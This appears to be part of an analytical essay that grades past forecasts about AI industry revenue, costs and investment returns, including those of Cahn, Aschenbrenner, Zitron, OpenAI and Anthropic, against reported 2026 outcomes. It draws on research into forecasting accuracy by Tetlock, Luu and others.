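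The result also depends on Cahn's two multipliers. Tully reported that chips and other equipment make up about 80% of a data center's cost. Using that share instead of Cahn's 50% would lower the revenue needed in late 2026 to about $1.1 trillion. Keeping the 50% share but lowering the users' margin from 50% to 30% would bring it to about $1.2 trillion. Adding a profit for cloud companies, which Cahn left out, would raise the total, as would counting the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, which aren't in Nvidia's sales.

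Other estimates are both higher and lower. Goldman Sachs, which also starts from Nvidia's expected sales, put AI investment in 2026 at $765 billion, and doubling that gives $1.5 trillion of required revenue. According to StrictlyVC, a newsletter about start-up investing, Cahn's mid-2026 update counted $1.5 trillion of infrastructure spending and concluded that the industry needed $3 trillion of revenue. He thought rising memory and construction costs had sharply increased the revenue needed for each unit of computing capacity.

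More seriously, the calculation compares different periods. The $200 billion was the revenue that one year's chips had to earn over their whole lives, but Cahn compared it with a single year's revenue. If chips last four years, his multiplier of four means that each dollar of Nvidia's sales has to bring in one dollar of revenue a year. Nvidia's sales for 2023 to 2025 add up to $407 billion, so those chips would need to bring in about $407 billion in 2026. The true figure is somewhat lower because Nvidia's total includes chips for video games.

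The generative AI market, which Exponential View estimates at nearly $200 billion a year, would cover about half of that. Chips sold in 2026 raise the requirement further, so a gap remains, but it is much smaller than it appears from the table.

### Did Cahn make a forecast?

In the 2023 essay, Cahn mainly asked founders what they would do with all the new computing power and invited them to contact him. He didn't predict that revenue would stay below $200 billion or say when the gap would close. In 2024, however, he wrote about what would happen "if my forecast comes to bear," so by then he saw the argument as a forecast. The argument's main conclusion was that investors would lose money, which is too vague to score because it doesn't specify when or which investors.

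In 2023 Cahn supported his argument by predicting that the chip shortage would turn into a glut and lower the cost of running AI. He was right about the cost but wrong to expect a lasting glut. By June 2024 most people he spoke to could get chips fairly easily, but the shortage later returned. In mid-2026 TechCrunch described chip prices as falling again, according to StrictlyVC, though Anthropic was still paying extra for short-term computing that summer.

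In 2024 Cahn predicted that Nvidia's coming B100 chip would bring "a final surge in demand," probably with another shortage. The shortage came, but Nvidia's sales kept growing through the launch of its next generation, Vera Rubin. Cahn also argued that renting out AI chips was becoming a commodity business in which prices would fall towards cost, as they had for airlines. Amazon's cloud profits don't support that so far, although much of that business is computing unrelated to AI.

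Cahn was less gloomy by December 2025, when he predicted in *AI in 2026* that data centers would face delays and users would adopt AI faster. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined run-rate revenue rose from about $29 billion in late 2025 to about $131 billion a year later, so adoption clearly accelerated in dollar terms. The growth rate barely changed, since their combined annual revenue had also more than quadrupled from 2024 to 2025.

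### Company projections and outcomes

Dividing an outcome by its forecast gives a simple measure of accuracy. A ratio above 1 means the forecast was too low. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Forecast | Forecast amount | Outcome | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue, second quarter of 2026 | 10.9 | 11.6 | 1.06 |
| Anthropic's run rate, end of July 2026 | Over 50 | Over 65 | About 1.3 |
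| OpenAI's run rate, fourth quarter of 2026 | About 62 | 50 at the end of November | About 0.8 |
| AI revenue of a large technology company, mid-2026 | 100 | 37 at Microsoft | 0.37 |

Anthropic reportedly gave investors both of its forecasts in the spring of 2026. Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) reports the July outcome. The July forecast was easy to beat. Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* reports that Anthropic's run rate had already passed $47 billion when it announced its funding round in late May. It needed to grow only about 6% more in two months, after more than doubling its revenue in a single quarter. A company that is raising money or preparing to sell shares has good reason to give investors a forecast it expects to beat.

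The News International's *OpenAI unveils l fourth-quarter internal revenue targets* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI ended November with $50 billion of annualized revenue, nearly 20% below its internal outlook for the quarter. That implies an outlook of about $62 billion. The quarter ends on 31 December, so OpenAI could still meet the forecast, but its annualized revenue would have to grow by almost 25% in one month.

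OpenAI's revenue rose by nearly 50% to $10 billion in the previous quarter as demand for its newer models and business products picked up, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. A company can grow fast and still miss an ambitious target, so the miss is better evidence about OpenAI's planning than about demand for AI.

Both companies predicted their costs less accurately than their revenue. OpenAI expected a gross margin of 46% in 2025 and got 33%. Anthropic got 40%, ten percentage points below its optimistic projection, because running its models for paying customers cost 23% more than it had planned. These figures come from reports in The Information, as quoted in journalist Ed Zitron's newsletter, Where's Your Ed At. Unexpectedly high demand can push revenue above forecast and margins below it. OpenAI attributed its margin shortfall to such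 demand, which had forced it to buy expensive computing at the last minute.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has described how dangerous such errors could become. He said that if revenue kept growing tenfold a year, it would reach $100 billion by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion by the end of 2027. If Anthropic bought computing on that assumption and revenue fell a fifth short, he said, it would inevitably go bankrupt. He was explaining why he wouldn't rely on the trend, so this wasn't a forecast, but the 2026 figure may turn out to be close. Anthropic's run rate was $81 billion at the end of October, and two more months of growth at October's pace would bring it to about $105 billion.

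### Aschenbrenner's $100 billion

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the boldest of these forecasts in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. He extrapolated from OpenAI's revenue, which was doubling about every six months, and suggested that a large technology company such as Google or Microsoft would reach $100 billion in annual AI revenue around mid-2026.

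The forecast was too high. Microsoft reported an AI run rate of $37 billion in the spring of 2026, and Amazon reported $15 billion. Anthropic, which was not a large technology company in 2024, came closest of the three, reaching about $65 billion by the end of July.

Extending the trend gives a more accurate forecast than his conclusion. OpenAI's revenue had grown from $1.6 billion in late 2023 to $3.4 billion by June 2024, according to the figures Cahn used. Doubling $3.4 billion every six months gives $54 billion by June 2026. Anthropic was above that level by July, and OpenAI, at more than $40 billion in August, was somewhat below it. Reaching $100 billion would have required revenue to double faster than every six months.

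When revenue grows this fast, a forecast that is far off on the amount may be only a few months off on the date. At Aschenbrenner's growth rate, a company with $65 billion in revenue would reach $100 billion in less than four months, and one with $37 billion would take almost nine. He was therefore much closer than someone who expected AI revenue to level off at $10 billion. A late result still counts as wrong under the scoring rules, because an investor who borrowed money expecting the result by mid-2026 would have had to repay it on time.

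### How definitions change the verdict

A growing company's run rate, which is its latest month's revenue multiplied by 12, exceeds its revenue over the past year. If a company takes in $1 billion in January and grows by 10% a month, its revenue for the year is $21.4 billion, but its run rate in December is $34.2 billion, or 60% more. OpenAI announced a run rate of $20 billion in November 2025 and had revenue of $13.1 billion for that year. A forecast that it would "reach $15 billion in 2025" was right if that referred to run rate, but wrong if it referred to the year's revenue.

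Anthropic's run rate is based on only about a month of sales, so an unusually busy month has a large effect on it. Ehsan (2026) calculated in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* that the run rate rose about 14% in October alone, from $71 billion to $81 billion. Anthropic warned in the filing that this growth will slow, possibly sharply. The run rate can also include charges to customers whom Anthropic later finds to have broken its rules.

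Companies also differ in how they count sales through partners. When a customer buys Claude through Amazon, Microsoft or Google, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue and records the partner's share as a sales and marketing cost, according to Futurum. If the customer pays $100, the partner keeps $20, and serving the customer costs $15, Anthropic's method gives revenue of $100 and a gross margin of 85%. Counting only the $80 it received as revenue would give a gross margin of 81%, with the same $65 profit after both costs.

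OpenAI reportedly leaves out such sales, so comparing the two companies' revenue overstates Anthropic's lead. Anthropic's revenue is probably still larger. For its $81 billion to shrink to OpenAI's $50 billion, partners would have to keep 38% of all Anthropic's revenue, including what customers pay it directly.

Accounting is a weaker explanation for a missed forecast. DoNews' *OpenAI年化营收较预期低200亿美元，拖累美股科技股下跌* (2026), an automatically generated Chinese news brief, put OpenAI's run rate at about $50 billion at the end of September, compared with market expectations of $70 billion. It attributed the gap to differences in how OpenAI and Anthropic count partners' sales. That explains the gap only if the $70 billion forecast was based on Anthropic's method. If the September figure is correct, OpenAI's run rate also didn't grow in October or November, which accounting can't explain.

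Press figures for Anthropic's revenue were accurate. Newspapers reported third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion before the company filed its results, which showed $16.96 billion. Willison (2026) quoted a Reuters columnist who had correctly described the run-rate formula in May. Profit figures were less reliable. Mowshowitz cited a Bloomberg report that Anthropic's adjusted operating margin was 11%, but the filed results show about 15%, so a forecast that the margin would exceed 12% would have looked wrong in October but correct in November.

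Mowshowitz noted that prediction markets lowered Anthropic's implied value by about 4% after the third-quarter revenue report, although revenue had grown by about 45% in three months. Traders may have expected more growth, but these markets were pricing the company, so they don't show what revenue traders had predicted.

### Scoring the skeptics

In Goldman Sachs's June 2024 report on generative AI, Jim Covello, the bank's head of stock research, expected companies to spend about $1 trillion on infrastructure and doubted that the technology would solve problems valuable enough to justify it. His only prediction with a timeframe was that investors' enthusiasm might fade if important uses didn't become more apparent within 12 to 18 months.

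An important use did appear in that time. Claude Code, which Anthropic launched widely in mid-2025, reached $1 billion of annualized revenue within six months. The condition in Covello's forecast wasn't met, and even if it had been, he had said only what "might" follow, so the forecast couldn't have been proved wrong. His broader question about whether the spending pays off was reasonable and is still unanswered.

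Zitron made stronger claims in a spring 2026 essay. He argued that OpenAI and Anthropic could not reduce their costs, because those costs rose in line with revenue. He called reports that Anthropic would generate cash by 2027 or 2028 "fantastical." He also thought neither company seemed serious about going public, since that would reveal terrible margins.

Anthropic's results have contradicted most of this. Its operations generated $6.6 billion in net cash in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra. Its revenue has risen much faster than its computing costs since late 2025, and it went public in November after disclosing an 85% margin on serving customers.

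In Zitron's favor, Anthropic still had an operating loss of $1.26 billion for those nine months. Its cash flow looks better than its profit partly because paying employees in shares uses no cash. But Zitron had written that Anthropic would probably lose $300 billion or more if it made $100 billion in annual revenue. At the third quarter's pace, it was losing about $2.3 billion a year on revenue of $68 billion.

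He was much closer on Anthropic's commitments, though still too low. He added up its reported deals with Google, Amazon, Microsoft, xAI and CoreWeave and estimated that it would owe $380 billion over four years. Anthropic later disclosed commitments of $451.6 billion through 2030, according to EconoTimes.

Zitron's argument also fits OpenAI better than Anthropic. EconoTimes calculated in *OpenAI's Adjusted Operating Loss Rises to About $10.9 Billion* (2026) that OpenAI lost more in the third quarter than it took in. Its quarterly operating loss has roughly doubled from the 2025 average of about $5.2 billion, but has fallen from 160% of revenue to about 109%, although the newer loss figure excludes some costs. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, quoted the Wall Street Journal's judgment that OpenAI "remains far off from profitability." Zitron's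 essay gave no date by which OpenAI would fail or run out of money, so his view of the company can't yet be judged right or wrong.

### Revenue doesn't settle the return

Even an exact revenue forecast wouldn't show whether the investment pays off, because the return also depends on how long the equipment lasts. Suppose a cloud company spends $100 billion on a data center that brings in $40 billion a year and costs $15 billion a year to run, leaving $25 billion a year to recover the $100 billion. If the equipment lasts four years, the company only breaks even. If it lasts five years, the return is about 8% a year, and if it lasts six, about 13%.

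Zitron sometimes overlooks how long the equipment lasts. He argued that Anthropic's annual revenue, then about $45 billion, couldn't cover one year of spending by Microsoft, Google, Meta or Amazon, but data centers don't need to earn back their cost in a year. He also estimated that the large cloud and internet companies need $3 trillion of AI revenue to break even. That estimate is more useful because it covers several years of investment. It matches Cahn's latest figure, though the two men counted different spending.

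It is also hard to tell how much of the demand is independent of the investment. Zitron pointed out that Google's backlog of signed contracts rose by about $225 billion in one quarter, while The Information put Anthropic's commitment to Google at $200 billion. Anthropic later disclosed a commitment of $121.3 billion for Google's cloud, which would still be more than half of the increase. The $200 billion figure may include chips that Anthropic's filing counts separately. Google and Amazon have both invested in Anthropic, and some of that money comes back to them as payments for computing.

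The suppliers' returns also include changes in the value of their shares in AI companies. Amazon recorded a pre-tax gain of $53.4 billion in the second quarter of 2026, mostly on its stake in Anthropic, according to Ehsan. That was more than the $46.0 billion in revenue its cloud business made in the following quarter. The gain would disappear if Anthropic's shares fell far enough, and it doesn't show that the data centers earn back what they cost, though a shareholder may still count it as a return on AI.

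According to StrictlyVC, Torsten Slok noted that Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all expect their free cash flow to grow rapidly in 2028. Such growth would be strong evidence for the optimists if the companies were still building, but if it came only from cutting construction, it would not show that the earlier spending had paid off.

### Scored claims

| Who | Date | Claim | Test | Verdict | Kind of reasoning | Financial stake |
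|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Cahn | September 2023 | The chip shortage will become a glut, and running AI will get cheaper | Both are true in December 2026 | Partly right: cheaper, but no lasting glut | Historical analogy | Sequoia invests in start-ups that benefit from cheap computing |
| David Cahn | June 2024 | The B100 will bring a final surge in demand for Nvidia's chips | Nvidia's sales fall after that generation, by December 2026 | Wrong | Historical analogy | Same as above |
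| Leopold Aschenbrenner | June 2024 | A large technology company will have $100 billion a year of AI revenue around mid-2026 | One reports that run rate by September 2026 | Wrong | Trend extrapolation | Was starting an AI investment firm |
| Jim Covello | June 2024 | Investors' enthusiasm may fade if important uses don't appear within 12 to 18 months | None, because of "may" | Too vague, and the condition wasn't met | Economic theory | Goldman Sachs trades shares and sells research |
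| Anthropic | Spring 2026 | Its run rate will pass $50 billion by the end of July | The reported run rate on that date | Right | Trend extrapolation | Was raising money and preparing to sell shares |
| Ed Zitron | Spring 2026 | Anthropic won't generate cash by 2027 or 2028 | Its operations use more cash than they bring in until the end of 2028 | Wrong: they brought in $6.6 billion in nine months of 2026 | Trend extrapolation | Sells subscriptions to a newsletter critical of AI companies |
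| OpenAI | 2026 | Its run rate will reach about $62 billion in the fourth quarter | The reported run rate at the end of December 2026 | Still open; nearly 20% short in November | Trend extrapolation | An internal target, so it had little to gain from publicity |

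## Which kinds of reasoning held up?

No kind of reasoning did clearly better than the others. Of the 44 claims in the six preceding tables, nine were right, three were partly right, 16 were wrong, nine are still open and seven are too vague to score. Of the 28 claims with a result, 32% were right, or 38% if each partly right claim counts as half.

| Kind of reasoning | Right | Partly right | Wrong | Still open | Too vague | Total |
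|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic theory | 4 | 0 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 16 |
| Scarce input | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| Historical analogy | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Trend extrapolation | 1 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| Technical convergence | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| All | 9 | 3 | 16 | 9 | 7 | 44 |

Three claims had split verdicts, and the tally counts each by the part that had a definite answer. David Friedberg's claim about new competitors therefore counts as right, while Jason Calacanis's claim about worthless models and Chamath Palihapitiya's claim about data owners count as wrong.

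With half credit, four of the five kinds of reasoning score between 38% and 44%. Trend extrapolation scores 20%, but one more correct claim would have raised it to 40%. The sample is small, chosen by hand and weighted towards famous claims, which tend to be bold and so easier to get wrong. It also draws heavily on a few sources, with 12 of the 44 claims coming from people at two investment firms, Sequoia and Andreessen Horowitz, and four from Luke Sernau's Google memo. The percentages therefore can't be used to rank the kinds of reasoning, and it is more useful to look at where particular arguments went wrong.

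### From similar models to worthless ones

Reasoning from technical convergence worked better for predicting technology than for predicting money. Friedberg was right that new companies would build competitive models, and Sernau was partly right that open models would catch up. But Sernau and Calacanis wrongly concluded that closed models would therefore earn little or nothing.

Similar performance among rival models removes profit only if three other conditions hold. The models have to be alike in everything else customers pay for, including reliability and the products built around them. Each company needs enough computers to serve its rivals' customers. Prices also have to fall faster than costs.

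Anthropic didn't meet that last condition in early 2026. By SemiAnalysis's estimate, its margin on inference rose because costs fell faster than prices.

Developers could still end up earning little because of what their suppliers charge. Expensive short-term computing, for example, contributed to Anthropic's loss in the third quarter of 2026. If suppliers' prices eventually use up developers' profits, people who predicted that convergence would keep those profits low will have predicted the result correctly but misidentified its cause.

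### Scarcity is easier to explain than to predict

Alexandr Wang and Palihapitiya both expected useful data to be scarce. Wang correctly expected developers to pay for new data. Palihapitiya expected much of the money to go to companies that already owned data, but it didn't, because developers could pay for substitutes.

"Profit follows whatever is scarce" is nearly always true in hindsight, because a high profit is a sign that customers couldn't easily buy elsewhere. It is little use as a forecast until someone names the scarce input. Between 2023 and 2026 it applied equally well to chips, data, electricity, general-purpose processors and memory. No one whose forecast was scored chose memory. The five inputs have different owners, so an investor who accepted the principle still wouldn't have known what to buy.

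To make a useful claim, a forecaster has to name the scarce input and explain why its supply won't expand and why buyers can't manage without it. Bloomberg's researchers named financial data, but GPT-4 still outperformed their model. Demis Hassabis based his successful forecast on the quality of Google's researchers, but Google also had its own chips, plenty of money and billions of users, so its recovery doesn't show that researchers were the decisive scarce input.

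### Theory, analogy and trend

Predictions based on economic theory held up best when they didn't depend on picking a winner. Ben Horowitz predicted that almost no company could sell its data. That prediction held because AI developers have many substitutes for any one collection of data, and it didn't require knowing which publishers would get contracts.

Sequoia's theory that model developers would leave applications to others relied on the assumption that great researchers wouldn't want to learn the details of every industry. Sequoia identified a real obstacle to entering the applications business but underestimated the reward. Even if researchers feel that way, a developer can hire other people to build products, and it has a strong reason to do so when an application company is reselling its model.

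The historical analogies differed in how many cases they used. Lauten and George looked at 262 software companies and concluded that established firms and start-ups would both gain, which has been right so far. Sernau compared Meta's position with Google's ownership of Chrome and Android, and wrongly called Meta the clear winner. A forecaster who studies hundreds of companies can see how often an outcome occurred, while one who starts from a single famous success can easily forget similar strategies that failed.

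Trend extrapolation's record looks worse than it should, because several of the failed forecasts didn't extend a measured trend. Leopold Aschenbrenner's forecast of $100 billion was nearly twice what the trend he cited implied. Wang and Xu extrapolated from executives' stated plans. Mark Zuckerberg assumed that because Llama had been catching up, it would take the lead. The one success, Anthropic's forecast of its July 2026 run rate, was made only about two months ahead and required little further growth.

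Looking further ahead is harder because small errors compound. Revenue that doubles every six months grows 16-fold in two years and 64-fold in three. If it doubles every seven months instead, it grows about 11-fold in two years and 35-fold in three. A forecaster who misjudges the doubling time by a month can therefore overestimate revenue after three years by more than 80%.

### Three claims at three dates

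The next table grades three claims as if each December had been the deadline. The first is Palihapitiya's February 2024 statement that models would have "no economic value," taken here to mean that no company selling mainly its own closed models makes an operating profit. The tally excludes this claim because it comes from the worked example on scoring.

| Claim | December 2024 | December 2025 | December 2026 |
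|---|---|---|---|
| Palihapitiya: models have no economic value | Right: OpenAI lost $8.8 billion | Right: OpenAI lost $20.9 billion and Anthropic more than $8 billion | Right for the year so far, wrong for Anthropic's second quarter |
| Gavin Baker: only ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Llama have lasting value | Plausible: Anthropic's run rate was about $1 billion | Wrong: Anthropic led Menlo's estimate of business spending on models | Wrong: Anthropic's revenue exceeded OpenAI's |
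| Sernau: people won't pay for restricted models | Wrong: OpenAI's revenue was $3.7 billion | Wrong: it was $13.1 billion | Wrong: OpenAI and Anthropic's combined run rate was about $131 billion |

The figures for OpenAI's operating losses come from TechSpot, and those for its revenue come from Tolomia (2026), in *OpenAI's leaked financials reveal soaring losses as it prepares to go public*. The figure for Anthropic's 2025 loss comes from Almazora (2026), in *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*.

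Only Sernau's prediction gets the same verdict on every date. Baker's list was defensible for about a year, while Anthropic was still small and Llama was close to the best closed models. Palihapitiya's claim would have looked right on the first two dates, but the 2026 verdict depends on the length of the period examined. According to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026), the second quarter was Anthropic's only profitable one in the past seven. A grader using the latest quarterly results would have called the claim wrong for the second quarter and right again for the third.

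Anyone grading these predictions in December 2024 would also have had to rely on press estimates of OpenAI's finances, because the company's audited accounts for 2024 became public only in 2026.

Whether a prediction looks right depends as much on the profit measure as on the date. TechSpot reports that OpenAI's direct cost of revenue was $2.65 billion in 2024 and $7.5 billion in 2025, which implies that its gross margin rose from about 28% to 43%. The Information reported a lower 2025 margin of 33%, presumably because it counted more costs. By either figure, customers paid more than the direct cost of serving them, even as OpenAI's operating loss more than doubled. A grader who took "economic value" to mean gross profit would have judged Palihapitiya's prediction wrong at every date.

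Net losses are a poor guide for 2025, as they are for 2026. In *We must pay Google the difference*, Dina (2026) attributes $34 billion of Anthropic's $42 billion net loss to an accounting charge. Published accounts disagree on OpenAI's 2025 net loss. Tolomia puts it at $38.5 billion and Cape Fear Advisors at $60.4 billion, though both start from the same operating loss.

### One boom decided many verdicts

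Many of the results depend on how much customers spent on AI agents in 2026. Anthropic's run-rate revenue was $4 billion in July 2025 and passed $9 billion by January 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* (2026). By the end of October it was $81 billion.

Most of that revenue came from customers paying for the tokens they used, and a smaller part from subscriptions. Agents use far more tokens per task than chatbots, so they are the most likely reason for the jump, although Anthropic doesn't publish how much of its revenue comes from agents.

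If that spending had stayed at its January level, at least five settled verdicts might be different:

- Anthropic would have missed its forecast for July.
- Ed Zitron's claim that Anthropic wouldn't generate cash would probably still be open.
- David Cahn's predicted glut of chips might have arrived.
- Cahn's "final surge" in demand for Nvidia's chips might really have been the last.
- Cursor might have kept its lead over Claude Code, which would have supported Sequoia's theory about user data.

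Several open claims, including C.J. Muse's forecast about chips and OpenAI's fourth-quarter target, depend on the same demand, so the claims are far from independent.

If *n* results have an average correlation of *r* with one another, they provide about as much information about an average as *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*) independent results. Nobody knows the correlation between these 28 verdicts, but even 0.1 would make them equivalent to about eight independent ones. With so few, chance alone could easily produce the differences between kinds of reasoning.

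### Did optimists do well only because the market grew?

Optimistic predictions did better than pessimistic ones. Of the 28 settled claims, 14 mainly predicted that some company, product or group would do well, and six of those were right. Eight mainly predicted weakness, such as falling sales or unsellable data, and of those one was right and one partly right. The other six fit neither group. These labels are judgments too, and a few claims could be classified differently.

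A growing market could produce this pattern even if the optimists had no skill. One way to test this is to separate claims about amounts of money from claims about relative position, because growth can raise every company's revenue but not every company's market share or rank.

The evidence mostly supports the growth explanation. All six of the pessimists' wrong claims predicted that an amount of money, such as OpenAI's revenue, Amazon's cloud profit or Nvidia's sales, would stay small or shrink, and rapid growth worked against all of them. Three optimistic claims also concerned amounts, and two were right. The other 11 optimistic claims were about relative position, prices or which product would prevail. Only four were right, about the same as the overall rate, so optimism gave forecasters little help in choosing winners.

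The growth forecasts required a judgment that demand would keep rising, so it would be unfair to dismiss them as luck. But someone can correctly predict that AI revenue will grow tenfold without knowing which company will keep the profit. The failed forecasts about Meta and data owners were also optimistic.

### What research on forecasting found

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the best-known study of expert predictions, which *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011) describes. Some 280 experts, including economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists, made about 28,000 predictions on politics and economics over many years. On average they did only slightly better than random guessing, and slightly worse than simple formulas that predicted more of the same.

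Most questions had three possible outcomes, such as whether a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position. Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that the experts divided ten points among the outcomes to show how likely each was. Tetlock then scored their calibration and discrimination. Good calibration means that events a person rates at 70% happen about 70% of the time. Good discrimination means giving high probabilities to things that happen and low ones to things that don't.

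Nobody can calculate what guessing would have scored on the AI claims, because they had no fixed list of answers. Their 32% hit rate is close to the 33% expected from guessing on a three-way question only by coincidence. Predicting "more of the same" is a more informative baseline. It would have matched at least five of the nine correct AI claims, including those about several clouds sharing the market and Anthropic holding its price. It would also have avoided at least ten of the 16 errors, because those claims predicted changes that didn't happen, such as a collapse in Amazon's cloud profits.

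That gives "more of the same" at least 15 correct answers out of 28, compared with the speakers' nine. The count is rough because "the same" can mean a constant level or a constant growth rate, but it is consistent with Tetlock's finding. The strategy has a serious weakness, since it would not have predicted the memory shortage or the size of the 2026 boom.

Tetlock found that forecasters' style of thinking mattered more than their credentials. "Foxes", who combined several ideas and expressed more doubt, made better forecasts than "hedgehogs", who applied one big idea to everything and were very confident. Foxes also changed their minds more when events surprised them, moving their estimates 59% as far as probability theory required, compared with only 19% for hedgehogs.

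The AI tables have only one or two claims per person, which is too few to label anyone a fox or a hedgehog. Tetlock had about 100 predictions per expert. Some of the excuses resemble those of his experts, who often said that they had nearly been right or that events would soon prove them right. They also remembered giving higher probabilities to what happened than they had. Two years after his forecast, Baker remembered its conditions differently, and defenders of Palihapitiya's claim can always say that the AI market isn't mature yet.

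Specialists did better in a later analysis. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) examined predictions made in 1988 and 1997 for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, though not on every topic. Expertise can therefore help with some questions about slow change, but AI prices and market shares have changed quickly.

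Studies of technology forecasts report widely different accuracy rates, largely because they define success differently. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) tested nine possible influences on accuracy in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* and found that only the method and the time horizon clearly mattered. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods were best at predicting when it would happen.

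Kott and Perconti (2018) report in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* that about 38% to 39% of the forecasts in that study succeeded when they looked up to ten years ahead, but only 14% did over longer periods. The study accepted an error of up to 30% of the forecast period, so a prediction made in 2010 for 2020 succeeded if the event happened between 2017 and 2023.

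That rule would give Aschenbrenner until about February 2027. Anthropic may well reach a $100 billion run rate by then, although a strict grader would object that he meant a company that was already large in 2024. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts were as likely to be too late as too early, which is a reason to doubt forecasters who say most of their misses were just too early.

Kott and Perconti reported much better results from their own study. They collected 81 forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020, and ten senior US Army scientists graded them. Each forecast got between four and ten assessments. The forecasts averaged 0.76 out of 1, with 0.87 for information technologies and 0.65 for technologies with physical effects, such as weapons and vehicles.

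A forecast could receive full marks in that study if a working system had passed its tests, even if no army had bought it. The researchers chose this standard because adoption also depends on market and competitive conditions. Forecasts of who profits from AI are mainly about those conditions, so they are harder to get right. The AI tables show a similar but small gap. With half credit, the five settled claims mainly about ability score 50%, and the other 23 score 35%.

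The researchers also removed qualifications such as "it is possible" before grading. Under that rule, Ramaswamy's warning that coding start-ups "may" have weak profits would probably count as right instead of too vague. Neither their study nor this tally penalizes anyone for important events that nobody predicted.

Muehlhauser (2019) concluded in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that we can learn little from studies like these about how well people forecast ten or more years ahead. The original forecasts were often vague, rarely included probabilities, and usually had no simple baseline for comparison. The forecasters also had little reason to aim for accuracy. The AI claims cover shorter periods but mostly have the same problems.

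### What Luu found about futurists

Dan Luu, a software engineer, graded old predictions by people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. Ray Kurzweil scored 7%, although a widely repeated claim puts his accuracy at 86%. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3% on the part of his book that Luu read, and the business writer Patrick Dixon scored 10%. Several others' predictions were too vague to grade.

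Luu thought futurists failed because they applied a few big ideas, especially exponential growth, to subjects they understood only superficially. Pessimists didn't seem to do better. The biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that mass starvation would occur in the 1970s, and when it didn't, he extended the prediction to include the 1980s.

For comparison, Luu looked at people with better records. The programmer Steve Yegge got the equivalent of four and a half out of nine predictions right, and Microsoft's leaders in the 1990s foresaw much about the internet. Luu attributes their success to detailed knowledge and access to information inside large technology companies. But Luu chose these examples from memory, and people tend to remember successful forecasters. The economist Bryan Caplan, by contrast, won 23 out of 23 bets mainly by betting against other people's unrealistic predictions of change.

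Strict grading also lowers the scores. Holden Karnofsky reached a more favorable conclusion in *The track record of futurists seems fine*, where he counts about half of Isaac Asimov's predictions and about 35% of Robert Heinlein's as correct. He admits there is no clear benchmark for "fine." Luu objects that Karnofsky's assessment of Kurzweil treats "weakly true" predictions as successes. They disagree partly about what counts as a correct prediction, which was also in dispute with the State of AI Report's grades.

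### Did people with a stake do worse?

The tables don't show that people with a financial stake made worse forecasts. The first group below contains companies, their employees, and investors with relevant holdings or planned bets. The second contains people who sell research, advice or commentary, including analysts at banks and brokers.

| Speaker's position | Right | Partly right | Wrong | Still open | Too vague | Total |
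|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company, employee or investor | 6 | 3 | 11 | 5 | 2 | 27 |
| Seller of research or commentary | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| No specific stake identified | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 7 |

With half credit, the first group scores 38%, the second 25% and the third 50%. But the second and third groups have only four settled claims each, so changing one verdict from wrong to right would raise either group's score by 25 percentage points. The third group also includes technology investors whose relevant holdings are unknown, so it can't be treated as a group of neutral observers.

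People who run or fund a company have a reason to exaggerate, which can make their forecasts worse, but they can also forecast better because they see orders, costs and customer complaints before anyone else. Wang was already selling new training data when he predicted that the market would grow. In December 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it was "maybe even the most likely world" that his company's revenue would pass OpenAI's within a year, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's run rate was then about twice Anthropic's. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had $17.0 billion of revenue and OpenAI had $10 billion.

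Amodei's forecast isn't in the tally, but it was a good one, and he had far better information about Anthropic's sales than outsiders did. He also had an obvious incentive to make it, and a listener in 2025 couldn't have told whether that information or that incentive influenced him more.

Inside information seems to help more in predicting a company's own sales than in predicting how it will fare against competitors. Zuckerberg knew more about Llama than almost anyone, yet he wrongly expected it to lead the industry. To be right, he also needed to know what OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were about to release. Steve Ballmer made a similar mistake as head of Microsoft when he said the iPhone had "no chance" of gaining significant market share. Luu notes that Microsoft's leaders at the time had information as good as their predecessors' a decade earlier.

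A company's forecasts about itself can also be biased downward, since it may prefer a forecast it can beat. Anthropic projected an operating profit of $559 million for the second quarter of 2026, according to The Next Web, and then earned $974 million.

Forecasts that went against the speaker's interests were no more reliable than others. Sernau wrote for colleagues, so he had little reason to impress investors, and he told them that their employer had no lasting advantage. Wang and Xu predicted a shift to open models although their firm had invested in OpenAI. Of the four settled claims from these forecasters, one was partly right and three were wrong. A speaker who argues against their own interests may be sincere but mistaken, even though people often trust such speakers.
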